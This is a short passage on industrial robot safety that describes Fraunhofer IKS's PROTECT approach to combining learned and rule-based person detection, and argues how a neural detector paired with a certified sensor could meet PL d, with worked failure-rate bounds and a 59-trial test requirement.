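Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is developing a compromise called PROTECT, which combines learned and rule-based detection of people. It distinguishes people from driverless vehicles, so a robot can slow down for a person and keep working when a vehicle passes. A system that keeps the network out of the safety function loses most of this benefit, because the robot has to slow down for vehicles if the certified sensor treats them as people. The institute acknowledges that certification is still hard to navigate, especially for AI components.

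I think the case against is right for a network that works alone but too strict for one that works with a different kind of sensor. In the example cell with the worker in the arm's path for half of every hour, the bound was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If a certified sensor also stopped the arm in 95% of the network's dangerous failures, the bound would fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the range for PL d.

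The 95% has to be measured, because a scanner at leg height might stop the arm almost every time somebody walks up to the bench but almost never when a seated worker leans forward. To show 95% with 95% confidence, the engineer would need to stage 59 independent network failures with the worker in realistic positions, and the sensor would have to stop the arm in all of them.
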